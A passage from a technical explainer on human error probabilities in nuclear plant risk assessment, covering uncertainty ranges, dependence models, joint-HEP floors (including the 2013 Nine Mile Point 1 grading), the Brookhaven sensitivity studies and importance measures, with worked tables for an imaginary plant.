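The same four printed numbers give totals that differ by a factor of 11. The highest total is partly an artefact, because about half of sequence B's share comes from draws in which H3 exceeds 1. Capping the draws at 1 lowers that total to 4.1e-5.

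The correction applies even if different people make the two errors years apart and neither error causes the other, provided the range expresses uncertainty about the average HEP. If the range instead describes differences among workers, and two workers do the tasks independently, the product of the means is correct. If one worker does both tasks, the same multiplier applies, this time because a worker who is more likely than average to err on one task is also more likely to err on the other.

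The NRC lets plant owners skip the full calculation if they can show that most of the important cutsets do not contain several events that rely on the same parameter. This test is workable for pumps, whose data come from identifiable records. It is less reliable for HEPs, because two entries on different lines of the handbook may both rest on the same weapons assembly data or the same judgment about control rooms without sharing a parameter.

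### HEPs near 1, and the beta distribution

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The draft handbook gives a probability of 0.20 (0.10 to 0.9) that someone checking another person's work without written materials misses an error. With an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is 2, one eighth of the distribution lies above 1, and the mean is 0.53. If the software replaces draws above 1 with 1, a programming choice few readers will see, the mean falls by about a third, to 0.34.

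Swain and Guttmann set bounds by hand to avoid this problem. They capped upper bounds at 0.999, and in one table they set the bounds for HEPs over 0.5 from the probability of success, so that an HEP of 0.9 has a range of 0.8 to 0.98. These bounds are sensible, but a lognormal curve fitted to them may still extend past 1. For a task under severe stress, their guideline is 0.03 to 0.75, and the lognormal with those percentiles has about 3% of its area above 1.

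SPAR-H, a shorter method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC and published in its present form in 2005, instead uses a beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1. The mean of a beta distribution with parameters α and β is α / (α + β). SPAR-H treats the analyst's HEP as the mean and sets α by a fixed rule that assumes as little as possible beyond that mean. For small HEPs α is close to 0.5, and β follows from the mean. An HEP of 0.003 gives α = 0.5 and β = 166, with a 5th percentile of 0.000012 and a 95th of 0.0115. The 95th percentile is close to the handbook's 0.01, but the 5th is about 80 times smaller than the handbook's 0.001.

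The rule spares the analyst from inventing an error factor, but it gives two tasks with the same HEP the same range, even if one HEP rests on a thousand trials and the other on a guess. At a mean of 0.5, it produces a curve that is highest at the two ends, with a 5th percentile of 0.006 and a 95th of 0.994. That curve would suit an analyst who thinks crews will nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, but it poorly describes an action that crews manage about half the time.

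Beta distributions are also easy to update. If a crew fails x times in n trials, the analyst adds x to α and n − x to β. Seven failures in seven attempts raise the mean from 0.025 to just under 0.3. This is a large correction from very little data, although 0.3 is still low for an action that no crew completed.

### Ranges calculated from data

IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's current method, starts from base HEPs for different kinds of mental failure and multiplies them by weights for conditions that make the task harder. The NRC supports both with human performance data, mostly from simulators of conventional reactors. The method includes an uncertainty analysis, but its instructions deal mainly with the chance that the crew runs out of time and contain little about errors of thinking.

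Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, tried to calculate the missing ranges. They were interested in microreactors and other new, more automated designs, for which there is little operator data. They built a small model with two base HEPs, each at three levels of difficulty, and two weights, each at five levels. Before seeing any data, they treated every base HEP from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, as long as harder levels had higher HEPs, and every weight from 1 to 5 as equally plausible. They then updated these distributions with 21 invented records, such as 2 errors in 100 trials, designed to resemble the NRC's collection in structure and quantity.

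In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the resulting HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. Where fewer than three records supported a condition, the ratio could reach 5 to 10. Radziszewski and Sakurahara compare the lower ratios with the typical error factors of other PRA inputs, but an error factor is the square root of this ratio, so their ranges correspond to error factors of about 1.4 to 1.9, and 2.2 to 3.2 where data are sparse. The widest range is only about as wide as Swain and Guttmann's for a tagging mistake.

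The figures are preliminary, and the two researchers are now applying the method to the full model and real data. The calculation should show which conditions most need new experiments, which a handbook range cannot do. But it assumes that the model combines the weights correctly and that simulator trials represent the plant. The invented data contain no records for four of the weight levels. For those levels, the calculation returns the starting assumption unchanged, and the width of the range depends on the decision that no condition can make an error more than five times as likely.

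## Dependence and minimum values for combined human errors

The calculation for Sequence B of the imaginary plant multiplies H2 by H3 as if they were independent. This method soon produces tiny numbers. If an accident requires three human errors with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01, the product is 1e-8, or one failure in a hundred million. Each of the three values is ordinary for a well-practised action, but hardly anyone believes that a crew could be so reliable over a whole accident.

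The errors usually have something in common. For example, a crew that misunderstands what has gone wrong may miss all three actions. Dependence is the rise in the probability of a second failure once a first has happened. Unlike the state-of-knowledge correlation, which comes from the analyst's estimates, dependence comes from what happens to the crew.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) lists many other common causes, including poor procedures, sudden illness, and distractions that come faster than the crew can handle. It cites a review of 35 events at operating plants, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination. Analysts can include few of these causes in a PSA.

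### THERP's five levels

In THERP, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has a formula for the probability of failing the second task after failing the first, based on N, the HEP of the second task by itself. The table applies the formulas to sequence B, where N is H3 = 0.02.

| Dependence | Formula | H3 after H2 has happened | Sequence B per year | Plant total per year |
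|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.02 | 1.0e-6 | 5.0e-6 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.069 | 3.5e-6 | 7.5e-6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.16 | 8.0e-6 | 1.2e-5 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 | 2.6e-5 | 3.0e-5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 5.0e-5 | 5.4e-5 |

High dependence amounts to assuming that half the time, whatever caused the first failure makes the second certain, and the other half of the time it has no effect. The probability of the second failure is then (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × N), or (1 + N) / 2, where N is its probability without dependence. At moderate dependence the second failure is certain one time in seven, and at low dependence one time in twenty. With high dependence, the plant's total rises about sixfold, and sequence B's share of it rises from 20% to 86%.

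At the higher levels of dependence, the original HEP has little effect on the result. If better training cut H3 from 0.02 to 0.002, the value under high dependence would fall only from 0.51 to 0.501. For small HEPs, the choice between zero and low dependence makes a large difference. An HEP of 0.001 becomes 0.051 at low dependence. In its 2005 good practices, the NRC expects low to moderate dependence to raise an HEP by a factor of 3 to 10. THERP's formulas give factors in that range for H3, but for an HEP of 0.001 they give 51 at low dependence and 144 at moderate dependence.

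To choose a level, analysts look for links between the two actions. The NRC asks whether the same people perform them close together in time, from the same procedures and cues, and in the same place. If nearly all these links are present, the analyst should generally assume very high or complete dependence. Most American utilities use software that checks for similar links and then applies THERP's numbers. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) describes the basis of those numbers as "obscure". Swain and Guttmann devised them for successive steps within a task, but analysts now apply them to separate actions that may be hours apart. The numbers are the same whether the crew has misunderstood the accident or turned the wrong switch, although a misunderstanding seems much more likely to make the next action fail too.

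### Setting a minimum

A joint HEP floor is a minimum value for the combined probability of several human errors in one cutset, which the analyst uses whenever the calculated product is lower. With a floor of 1e-6, the product of 1e-8 from the three errors above rises a hundredfold. Low dependence throughout would already give 3e-6, so in this example the floor changes the result only if the analyst has judged at least some of the errors to be independent. If the errors are in fact highly dependent, their combined probability is 0.001 × 0.5005 × 0.505, or about 2.5e-4, and the floor is still about 250 times too low.

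Many early PRAs set a minimum of 1e-4 for any single human error and often did not consider dependence explicitly. The NRC suggested in 2005 that the combined probability of the errors in a sequence should not go below about 1e-5 "unless otherwise justified". It reasoned that analysts do not usually model random events such as a heart attack, and can hardly argue that these never happen. This minimum applies to the final estimate, whereas the 0.05 minimum applies to combined screening values, which detailed analysis can later reduce.

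In an EPRI survey of six utilities, three set no minimum for the joint probability of combined errors. The others used minimums between 1e-5 and 5e-7, usually lower when the crew had more time. EPRI then proposed minimums that depend on the circumstances. For a single simple action, the minimum is 1e-4 if time is short or something might distract the crew, 1e-5 if the action is familiar and there is plenty of time, and 1e-6 if failure is almost inconceivable. For combined errors, it is 1e-5 at low dependence and 1e-6 at very low dependence. EPRI sets no minimum for errors that meet its criteria for independence. The actions must serve different safety functions, be separated in time, and have a successful action between them, which would show that the crew had regained its understanding of the situation.

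EPRI set the 1e-4 value slightly below the typical hardware failure probability so that unexplained human errors would not outweigh equipment failures in the results. This is a sensible way to keep a model useful, but it does not show how often crews fail. EPRI acknowledged that the earlier limits were based on judgment and that none had objective evidence to support it.

Later attempts to support these minimum values with evidence have had little success. Guidance for SPAR-H sets a minimum of 1e-5 for a single error, based partly on the rate of cardiac deaths among men in their forties and fifties, about one in a million per hour, and partly on the NRC's minimum for combined errors. The cardiac death rate is probably too pessimistic a basis, since the rest of the crew would still be there, and the NRC's minimum is not supported by data.

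Researchers have also searched simulator records for errors that the usual methods leave out. In 107 simulated emergencies, lasting a total of 2,362 minutes, crews twice harmed a safety function by operating equipment that their procedures had not called for. The researchers estimated a rate of 4.4e-4 per minute under ordinary conditions, then allowed for correction by colleagues, a technical advisor and the next shift. For an action with more than eight hours to spare and 30 minutes of work, this gave 1.1e-5, close to the customary minimum. But this estimate is based on only two errors, and the factor of 0.05 for the advisor is THERP's value for low dependence. If the crew has between 30 minutes and eight hours, no new shift arrives, and the same calculation gives 3.3e-4.

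### The floor at Nine Mile Point 1

On 16 April 2013, the first reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York State was shut down for refuelling. A contractor opened the wrong electrical cabinet, and a safety interlock on the door cut off one of the plant's direct current supplies. The operators tried three times to restore it, using poorly written procedures, and on the third attempt the returning power tripped the only pump that was cooling the fuel. They restored cooling in about half an hour. Without cooling, the water would have taken nearly two hours to boil and about nine hours to fall far enough to uncover the fuel.

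The NRC grades such events by colour. Green means very low safety significance, and White, the next grade, starts at a core damage probability of 1e-6 and brings extra inspections. *Nine Mile Point Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2* (2013), an NRC letter to the plant's owner, reports an analyst's calculation of the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. Core damage would have required the crew to fail to restore cooling (HEP 4.2e-4) and then fail to add water (HEP 2e-5). The analyst found no dependence between the main errors, and their product is less than 1e-8. An NRC manual set a minimum of 1e-6 for combined errors, so the analyst used that instead.

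| Joint HEP floor | NRC's core damage probability | Owner's core damage probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1e-8 | 5.6e-8 |
| 1e-7 | 1.4e-7 | 1.6e-7 |
| 5e-7 | 5.4e-7 | 5.6e-7 |
| 1e-6 | 1.1e-6 | 1.1e-6 |

The two models agree closely in every row, so the floor alone decided the grade. The loss of cooling had already happened, so the analyst gave it a probability of 1, and the result is little more than the floor. The unrounded result was 1.05e-6, just inside the White range. With the 1e-5 floor from the NRC's good practices, it would have been about ten times higher.

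The analyst also defended the figure by noting that the crew had already missed a signal in the alarm log, a computer display and an alarm in the control room. From experience, the analyst put the chance of further uncorrected mistakes over nine hours at about one in a million. The owner pointed out that 14 licensed operators were on site that day, but the analyst followed the THERP handbook and counted only four people. Swain and Guttmann had not known how to credit extra staff, and they noted that several additional qualified people were present during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island while wrong diagnoses continued for more than two hours.

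The owner met the NRC in November and showed that the operators had identified the problem quickly, that steam and humidity would also have alerted staff if the water had boiled, and that there were several ways to add water. In December the NRC (2013) replaced the preliminary grade with a final grade of Green. Sheehan (2014), an NRC spokesman, credited the owner's arguments, videos and additional analysis, and did not mention the minimum value for combined human errors.

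### A prompt or an absolute limit

The NRC's wording in 2005 allowed a calculated value below the floor if the analyst could justify it. EPRI thought the floor might have been meant as a "sort of trigger" for the analyst to look again for a dependence they had missed. If they found none, the low value could stay. The manual applied at Nine Mile Point, as quoted in the NRC letter, instead has the analyst always assume some dependence, "even if the specific reason for that dependence cannot be identified".

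There is a good case for the strict rule. The floor is meant to cover common causes that nobody has thought of, and an analyst who looks for a common cause and finds none has learned little about those. The quality of dependence analysis also varies greatly between plants. PSA software discards cutsets below a cut-off frequency, so a combination wrongly treated as independent may be removed before a reviewer can see it.

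The strict rule can also distort the result, as Presley and colleagues show with two cutsets that share an initiating event. One needs errors 1, 2 and 3, and the other needs errors 1, 2 and 4. A floor of 1e-5 in each cutset makes their combined probability, given the initiating event, 2e-5. But if the floor represents a heart attack that would defeat either set of actions, the correct figure is 1e-5, because both cutsets count the same heart attack. A large model may repeat this mistake in many cutsets. The floor also gives the same value to an accident with two or three chances of recovery as to one with four or five, and it does not help the plant find improvements.

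Presley and colleagues admit that neither 1e-5 nor 1e-6 has a particular technical basis, and call both convenient because they "coincide with commonly used decision thresholds". That overlap is awkward in a case like Nine Mile Point, where the event has already happened and human errors alone could turn it into core damage. A 1e-6 floor then makes the event at least White, however good the crew's training and procedures are. EPRI reported in 2010 that a floor of 1e-5 was turning findings of very low risk into White ones.

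Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the main model and add it in a separate calculation. If adding it does not change the decision, the analyst records this and stops. If it does, the analyst writes a detailed account of how the accident would unfold and what would help the crew recover from an early mistake. The separate calculation shows the decision-maker how much the result depends on the floor, which a single total does not. The written account cannot rule out unknown causes, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give them.

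### Modelling the common cause

Newer methods require the analyst to explain why one failure would lead to another. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) provides the dependence analysis for IDHEAS-ECA. The analyst checks whether two actions share a function or system, personnel, a location or a procedure, or occur close together in time. If none of these applies, the errors are independent. If both actions use the same faulty procedure and the crew has no chance to recover from the fault, dependence is complete.

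In other cases, the analyst asks how the first failure would change the conditions for the second. For example, it might leave less time, or fix a wrong idea of the accident in the crew's minds. A quick version of the method assigns each such effect a probability Pd, and combines these with the second action's own HEP, P2:

dependent HEP = 1 − (1 − P2) × (1 − Pd1) × (1 − Pd2) × …

If P2 = 0.02 and the two effects are 0.05 and 0.01 (invented values), the dependent HEP is 0.078. THERP's formulas for low, moderate and high dependence are special cases of this equation, with a single effect of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 respectively. The new method improves on them by giving a stated cause for each number. A fuller version re-estimates the second HEP under the worse conditions.

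Kichline and colleagues write that even when the analyst has ruled out every effect of dependence, the pair of errors remains subject to the minimum joint HEP where one applies, though they do not explain how to apply it. They also allow an analyst to skip the dependence analysis if the minimum is already larger than any effect dependence could have.

EPRI published a different method in 2025. Under the older approach, analysts searched the cutsets for combinations of human errors and could find tens of thousands to examine. In the new method, described in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026), analysts group the actions that serve one purpose, describe a single failure of thinking that would defeat the whole group, and add that failure to the model as a separate event. This is much like how engineers already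 model faults that disable several similar pumps at once.

One example concerns the seals that stop reactor water leaking out around the main coolant pumps. Seven operator actions protect the seals. Analysts can estimate the probability of a failure common to all seven by taking the lowest probability of a thinking error among them, which is 1.4e-4, or by analysing the common failure from scratch. In the analysis from scratch, every cause in the standard method was negligible or inapplicable, so the analysts considered a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem and used a recommended value of 5e-4.

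Thornsbury and colleagues derive that value from EPRI's 2010 minimum of 1e-5 for low dependence. They raise the minimum to 5e-5 because the uncertainty is large, then multiply by ten because extra staff may not arrive within an hour. The crew could make this mistake, and Thornsbury and colleagues mention a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant during which operators neglected seal cooling. But the value still depends on the judgment used to set EPRI's minimum. In April 2026 peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method, although they asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the common failures.

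The method also keeps a minimum value for combined errors, modelled as a separate event that represents dependence nobody has analysed. The analyst attaches this event to almost every operator error during an accident, so the software treats it as the same event wherever it appears and counts it only once across combinations of errors.

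## Sensitivity studies: changing every human error probability at once

In a sensitivity study, the analyst deliberately changes some of a PSA's inputs and recalculates the result. GE Nuclear Energy's engineers ran one when they multiplied their HEPs by four. In the 1980s, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the NRC, raised or lowered all the HEPs together in each of three American plants' PRA models, by factors of up to 29 at one plant.

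*A Risk Methodology to Evaluate Sensitivity of Plant Risk to Human Errors*, by Samanta, Wong and colleagues, gave three reasons for moving every HEP in the same direction, even though some estimates are probably too high and others too low. Analysts choose HEPs by judgment and may be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The HEPs are averages, which many causes can shift. And the performance of a plant's whole operating staff can improve or decline. A Monte Carlo calculation that draws each HEP separately misses such common shifts.

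### All four HEPs in the imaginary plant

If the analyst multiplies the four HEPs of the imaginary plant by the same factor k, sequence A grows in proportion to k and sequence B, with its two human errors, in proportion to k². Sequence C stays at 3e-6 and sequence D stays negligible, so the total is about

total = 3e-6 + (1e-6 × k) + (1e-6 × k²).

| Factor k | Sequence A | Sequence B | Sequence C | Total per year |
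|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1e-7 | 1e-8 | 3e-6 | 3.1e-6 |
| 1 | 1e-6 | 1e-6 | 3e-6 | 5.0e-6 |
| 2 | 2e-6 | 4e-6 | 3e-6 | 9.0e-6 |
| 5 | 5e-6 | 2.5e-5 | 3e-6 | 3.3e-5 |
| 10 | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 3e-6 | 1.1e-4 |

Multiplying every HEP by ten raises the total about 23-fold, but dividing every HEP by ten cuts it by only 38%. Even if operators never made a mistake, the 3e-6 from sequence C would remain. Risk at this plant would therefore rise much more if its crews got worse than it could fall if they improved.

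The formula stops working at k = 50, where H3 reaches 1 and cannot rise further. This ceiling matters more when the HEPs start high. With all four at the screening value of 0.5, the plant's total is 2.6e-3. Multiplying them by ten, with each capped at 1, raises the total to 1.0e-2, only about four times as high. An analyst who looked only at the ratios would conclude that human error matters far less in the model with the exaggerated HEPs.

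In a large model, the software's cut-off frequency can also remove cutsets that would matter if the HEPs were higher. Suppose a cutset has a hardware part of 1e-5 per year and three human errors of 0.01 each. Its frequency is 1e-11 per year, so a cut-off of 1e-10 removes it, but with HEPs ten times higher its frequency would be 1e-8. Samanta and colleagues avoided this by setting the HEPs to 1 before applying the cut-off, so they dropped only cutsets that would fall below it even if every human error occurred.

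### How three analysts set the ranges

The Brookhaven researchers had little evidence on how far a true HEP might lie from its estimate, so they relied on judgment. For the LaSalle plant, Wong and colleagues sorted the 83 human errors into six groups, such as repairs to the emergency diesel generators. Three human reliability analysts then independently rated each of the five sources of uncertainty described earlier as making a small, moderate or large contribution to the HEPs in each group.

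This gave 30 ratings per analyst, and all three analysts agreed on 13. On three others the ratings ranged from small to large, so the analysts met and settled these by discussion. They left the milder disagreements unresolved. Wong and colleagues then converted small to a factor of 2, moderate to 6 and large to 10, and averaged the three analysts' figures. The scale assumes that every source has some effect and that none accounts for more than a factor of 10.

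| Source of uncertainty | Ordinary actions with HEPs from simulator trials | Diesel generator repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of data | 2 | 10 |
| Inexact models | 3 | 9 |
| Differences between tasks | 2 | 9 |
| The analyst | 2 | 3 |
| Differences among personnel | 7 | 7 |
| Total error factor | 15 | 29 |

A few actions got a total of 28 although their HEPs also came from simulator trials. One was injecting a boron solution to stop the nuclear reaction. Doing this at a real plant can shut it for months while workers clean up. A simulator trial has no such consequence, so Wong and colleagues thought operators might behave differently in a real accident.

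The formula for combining the five figures was meant to give the widest range, but it adds the contributions. If the sources of uncertainty were independent factors that multiply the HEP, the same ratings would give an error factor of about 13 for the ordinary actions and about 87 for the diesel repairs. The width of the range therefore depends on how the uncertainties are assumed to combine, as well as on the analysts' ratings.

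For the main calculation, the researchers multiplied every HEP by the same factor, then by increasingly larger factors. Each HEP rose until it reached its own upper bound or 1. They also divided the HEPs in the same way until each reached its lower bound.

### Results at Surry, Oconee and LaSalle

Samanta, Hall and Kerr first studied Surry, a pressurized water reactor in Virginia that WASH-1400 had analysed. The core melt frequency rose sharply when they increased the human error probabilities (HEPs), but cutting the HEPs tenfold only halved it, because hardware failures dominated. When they raised the minimum value for a single HEP to 0.001, human errors began to outweigh hardware failures, and the core melt frequency became much more sensitive to changes in the HEPs. The choice of minimum, which an analyst might make as a harmless precaution, therefore changed the estimate of how much human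 error mattered at Surry.

Oconee, a pressurized water reactor in South Carolina, had a newer PRA, from 1984, with much more detail on what operators do during an accident. The PRA for LaSalle, the boiling water reactor, was still in draft in 1988.

| | Oconee | LaSalle |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors varied | 223 | 83 |
| Core melt frequency with the original HEPs | 7.87e-5 | 3.80e-5 |
| With all HEPs at their upper bounds | 3.10e-2 (394 times higher) | 3.87e-4 (10 times higher) |
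| With all HEPs at their lower bounds | 2.3e-6 (34 times lower) | 1.1e-5 (3.5 times lower) |

The highest figure for Oconee would mean a core melt about every 32 years at a single reactor. In *Risk Sensitivity to Human Error*, Samanta, Wong and colleagues traced more than 60% of it to an accident sequence that begins when the plant's instruments and controls lose their compressed air. Cutsets with three human errors made up 90% of that sequence's original frequency. These errors include failing to start a separate emergency facility within 30 minutes (HEP 0.1), failing to restore the air supply within an hour (0.1) and failing to try cooling the core with the high-pressure injection pumps (0.01).

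If a cutset contains three human errors, multiplying every HEP by k multiplies the cutset's frequency by k³. When Samanta and colleagues divided the HEPs by five, the sequence's frequency fell by a factor of 120, close to 5³ = 125. When the HEPs are multiplied by ten, the two that start at 0.1 reach 1, and beyond that only the third can increase. The total for Oconee rose more slowly above a factor of ten.

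At LaSalle, losses of outside electrical power accounted for about 75% of the core melt frequency, and the crew's main task was to get power back. Many of these recovery actions had HEPs between 0.2 and 1, so they could rise at most fivefold before reaching 1. The plant's analysts had used simulator trials for 58 of the 83 HEPs, but most of the sensitivity came from the other 25. They had collected their best data on the errors that mattered less, partly because a control room simulator cannot show whether workers will repair a diesel generator in time.

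### Why Oconee was so much more sensitive than LaSalle

The ratio was 394 at Oconee and 10 at LaSalle, which might suggest that LaSalle tolerates poor crews far better. To test this, Wong and Higgins changed the Oconee model to resemble LaSalle's and repeated the calculation in *Comparison of Risk Sensitivity to Human Errors*.

| Version of the Oconee model | Original core melt frequency | With HEPs at their upper bounds | Ratio |
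|---|---|---|---|
| All human errors varied | 7.87e-5 | 3.10e-2 | 394 |
| Pre-accident and commission errors held fixed | 7.87e-5 | 1.81e-2 | 230 |
| Errors that serve one safety function merged | 7.87e-5 | 9.10e-3 | 116 |
| Both changes | 7.87e-5 | 4.07e-3 | 52 |
| LaSalle, for comparison | 3.80e-5 | 3.87e-4 | 10 |

Merging had the larger effect of the two changes. The Oconee analysts had often listed three or four human errors in a cutset where the LaSalle analysts would have listed one or two. In the three most important sequences, Wong and Higgins therefore combined errors that appeared in the same cutset and concerned the same safety function. The original core melt frequency did not change, so the probability of each merged error must have been about equal to the product of the probabilities of the errors it replaced.

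The imaginary plant shows why this lowers the ratio. H2 and H3 have a combined probability of 1e-4. If the analyst enters them as one error with that HEP, the total is still 5.0e-6. But when all the HEPs are ten times higher, sequence B grows tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The total rises to 2.3e-5, which is less than five times the original, compared with 23 times when the two errors were entered separately, even though the plant and its crews are the same. Assuming high dependence between H2 and H3 also lowers the ratio, to about 11, but the starting total is higher.

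Wong and Higgins also held pre-accident errors and commission errors (wrong actions, as opposed to omissions) at their original HEPs. The Oconee model contained many of both, but LaSalle's had only four pre-accident errors and no commission errors. LaSalle's analysts had removed most pre-accident errors after noting the plant's excellent procedures and repeated independent checks. That judgment may have been fair, but a sensitivity study cannot test it, because an error missing from the model has no HEP to raise. Wong and colleagues declined to draw any conclusion about how sensitive LaSalle was to such errors.

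Another part of the difference arises because an HEP cannot exceed 1. The human errors that drove the results had a mean HEP of 0.36 at LaSalle and 0.016 at Oconee. An HEP of 0.36 can rise less than threefold before it reaches 1, while one of 0.016 can rise more than sixtyfold. When Wong and Higgins raised 18 important Oconee HEPs to a mean of 0.36 and left the rest of the model unchanged, the ratio fell from 394 to 22. This version of Oconee has a higher core melt frequency than the original, yet the ratio makes it look much less vulnerable to human error.

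Wong and Higgins did not combine the higher HEPs with the other two changes, so the table does not show exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap. Some of the gap is real, because LaSalle has more varied and more automatic safety systems, while Oconee's operators have to do more by hand. Wong and Higgins expected the two models to agree most closely on accidents that start with a loss of outside power, but even there they could not match any human error in one plant's 25 leading cutsets with one in the other's. They advised caution in any comparison between plants.

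A low ratio can mean that a plant depends little on its operators, that the analysts had already assumed the operators would often fail, or that they had left errors out. The reader has to look at the original HEPs and the list of modelled errors to tell which. A high ratio is also ambiguous, since it may come from describing one task as three independent ones.

### What the Brookhaven researchers claimed

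Samanta and colleagues called the extreme core melt frequencies hypothetical, because they came from using PRA models beyond their original purpose. They did not expect all the HEPs at a plant to reach their bounds together, and thought that changes by a factor of 3 to 10 were of more practical interest. Even a fivefold increase in HEPs raised the core melt frequency at Oconee 33-fold. The researchers wanted to learn which kinds of human error affected risk most, so that plants could improve training and procedures where it would help most.

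The Oconee and LaSalle studies also varied the HEPs in groups. At both plants, errors during an accident mattered more than errors before it, and tasks that control room operators share with staff elsewhere in the plant were among the most important. At Oconee, the core melt frequency rose when pre-accident errors became more common but hardly fell when they became rarer. Samanta and colleagues concluded that the plant should keep these errors from increasing but need not spend effort on reducing them.

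Such rankings do not depend on any HEP being exactly right, but they do depend on the model. At Surry the order was reversed, and pre-accident errors mattered more than errors during an accident. The difference may be partly due to the plants, but WASH-1400 also modelled operators' actions during an accident in much less detail and left out most of the recovery actions that the Oconee study included. Adding a recovery action with an HEP of 0.1 makes a cutset ten times less frequent, but also gives it another factor that grows when all the HEPs rise. A more thorough analysis can therefore both lower the estimated risk and make it more sensitive to human error.

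### What current guidance asks for

The NRC's current guidance on uncertainty in PRAs is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855). In it, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) distinguish uncertainty about the values of inputs, about how to model something, and about what the model leaves out. They ask whether any of these could change how the result compares with the limits that apply to the decision. The report revises the NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), and the NRC still listed no later version in August 2026.

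EPRI wrote its 2008 report as a companion to this guidance. It has the analyst recalculate the total with every HEP, including those that allow for dependence, at its 95th percentile, and again with every HEP at its 5th percentile or at zero. EPRI recommends the same pair of runs for faults that disable several similar components at once. The analyst compares the high results with the NRC's limits of 1e-4 per year for core damage and 1e-5 per year for a large early release of radioactivity. EPRI wants analysts to do this before they use the model for any decision, so that they know how much human error could affect the answer.

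Suppose the four HEPs of the imaginary plant are medians. If each has an error factor of 10, setting them to their 95th percentiles multiplies them by ten, and the total of 1.1e-4 is just over the limit. If each has an error factor of 3, the total is 1.5e-5, well below the limit. The strictness of the test therefore depends on the ranges the analyst has already chosen, and the Brookhaven researchers used much wider ones. EPRI concedes that the 95th percentile may not be an upper bound if a different method would give a very different HEP.

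The chance that all four HEPs are at or above their 95th percentiles also depends on how the analyst's errors are related. It is about 6 in a million if the errors are unrelated and 1 in 20 if they are perfectly correlated. The run gives the same total in both cases, so a decision-maker has to ask what the estimates have in common to judge how seriously to take it.

Comparing the total with a fixed limit avoids the problem that the ceiling causes for ratios. The imaginary plant with every HEP at 0.5 has a ratio of only four, but its total of 2.6e-3 is far above 1e-4 before the analyst changes anything. Neither method can reveal an error that is missing from the model. Drouin and colleagues treat such gaps as a separate kind of uncertainty, and their remedies include monitoring the plant after the decision and correcting what goes wrong.

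## Importance measures: ranking failures by their effect on risk

Raising every HEP at once shows how much human error could matter in total, but not which error a plant's owner should work on. To find that out, analysts rank failures by an importance measure. They calculate it for each failure by changing only that failure's probability in the model and seeing how much the total risk changes.

### Four measures from one straight line

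Four common importance measures follow from the linear formula for core damage frequency, aH + b, where aH is the contribution from cutsets that contain the error.

Birnbaum importance is the slope a. It equals the core damage frequency if the error always happened minus the frequency if it never did, so it is a frequency per year, not a ratio. Fussell-Vesely importance is the fraction of the total core damage frequency that comes from cutsets containing the error. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which the total would rise if the error were certain. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the total would fall if the error never happened. The table gives all four for the imaginary plant.

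| Measure | Formula | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEP | H | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Birnbaum (per year) | a | 1e-4 | 2e-4 | 5e-5 | 1e-7 |
| Fussell-Vesely | aH / (aH + b) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Risk achievement worth | (a + b) / (aH + b) | 21 | 41 | 11 | 1.02 |
| Risk reduction worth | (aH + b) / b | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.0002 |

H1, H2 and H3 tie on Fussell-Vesely because sequences A and B each contribute 1e-6 per year. They also tie on risk reduction worth, which equals 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely) and so always gives the same ranking. RAW separates them, and H2 ranks highest because its HEP is the lowest of the three and can therefore increase by the largest factor. If the crew always made this error, sequence B would become 200 times more frequent. H4 ranks lowest on every measure.

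Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth (RAW) for the NRC. Risk reduction worth helps an owner choose improvements, because it shows how much risk an improvement could remove. RAW helps with maintenance and reliability programmes, because it shows how much risk would rise if something that now works well stopped doing so.

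RAW and Fussell-Vesely importance can rank the same errors very differently. In GE Nuclear Energy's reactor assessment, miscalibrating the water level sensors has a RAW of 25.8 but a Fussell-Vesely importance of only about 0.0005, because its HEP is so low. The operators' failure to start the high-pressure pumps by hand has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.16 but a RAW of only about 2.4, because its HEP is already 0.1. The pump error therefore matters more to an owner who wants to reduce current risk, and the calibration error to one who worries that standards may slip.

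### When the HEP itself is wrong

Suppose the analyst knows very little about H1. The next table recalculates its measures for four possible values and keeps everything else fixed.

| H1 | Total per year | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.1e-6 | 1e-4 | 0.024 | 25 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 5.0e-6 | 1e-4 | 0.20 | 21 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.4e-5 | 1e-4 | 0.71 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
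| 0.5 | 5.4e-5 | 1e-4 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 13.5 |

The Birnbaum value stays at 1e-4 per year because it does not depend on H. Fussell-Vesely is nearly proportional to H as long as the error causes only a small part of the risk, so a tenfold mistake in a small HEP produces nearly a tenfold mistake in the measure. RAW has H only in its denominator, so it changes little while aH is much smaller than b, falling only from 25 to 21 between the first two rows. It drops quickly once the error dominates the total risk.

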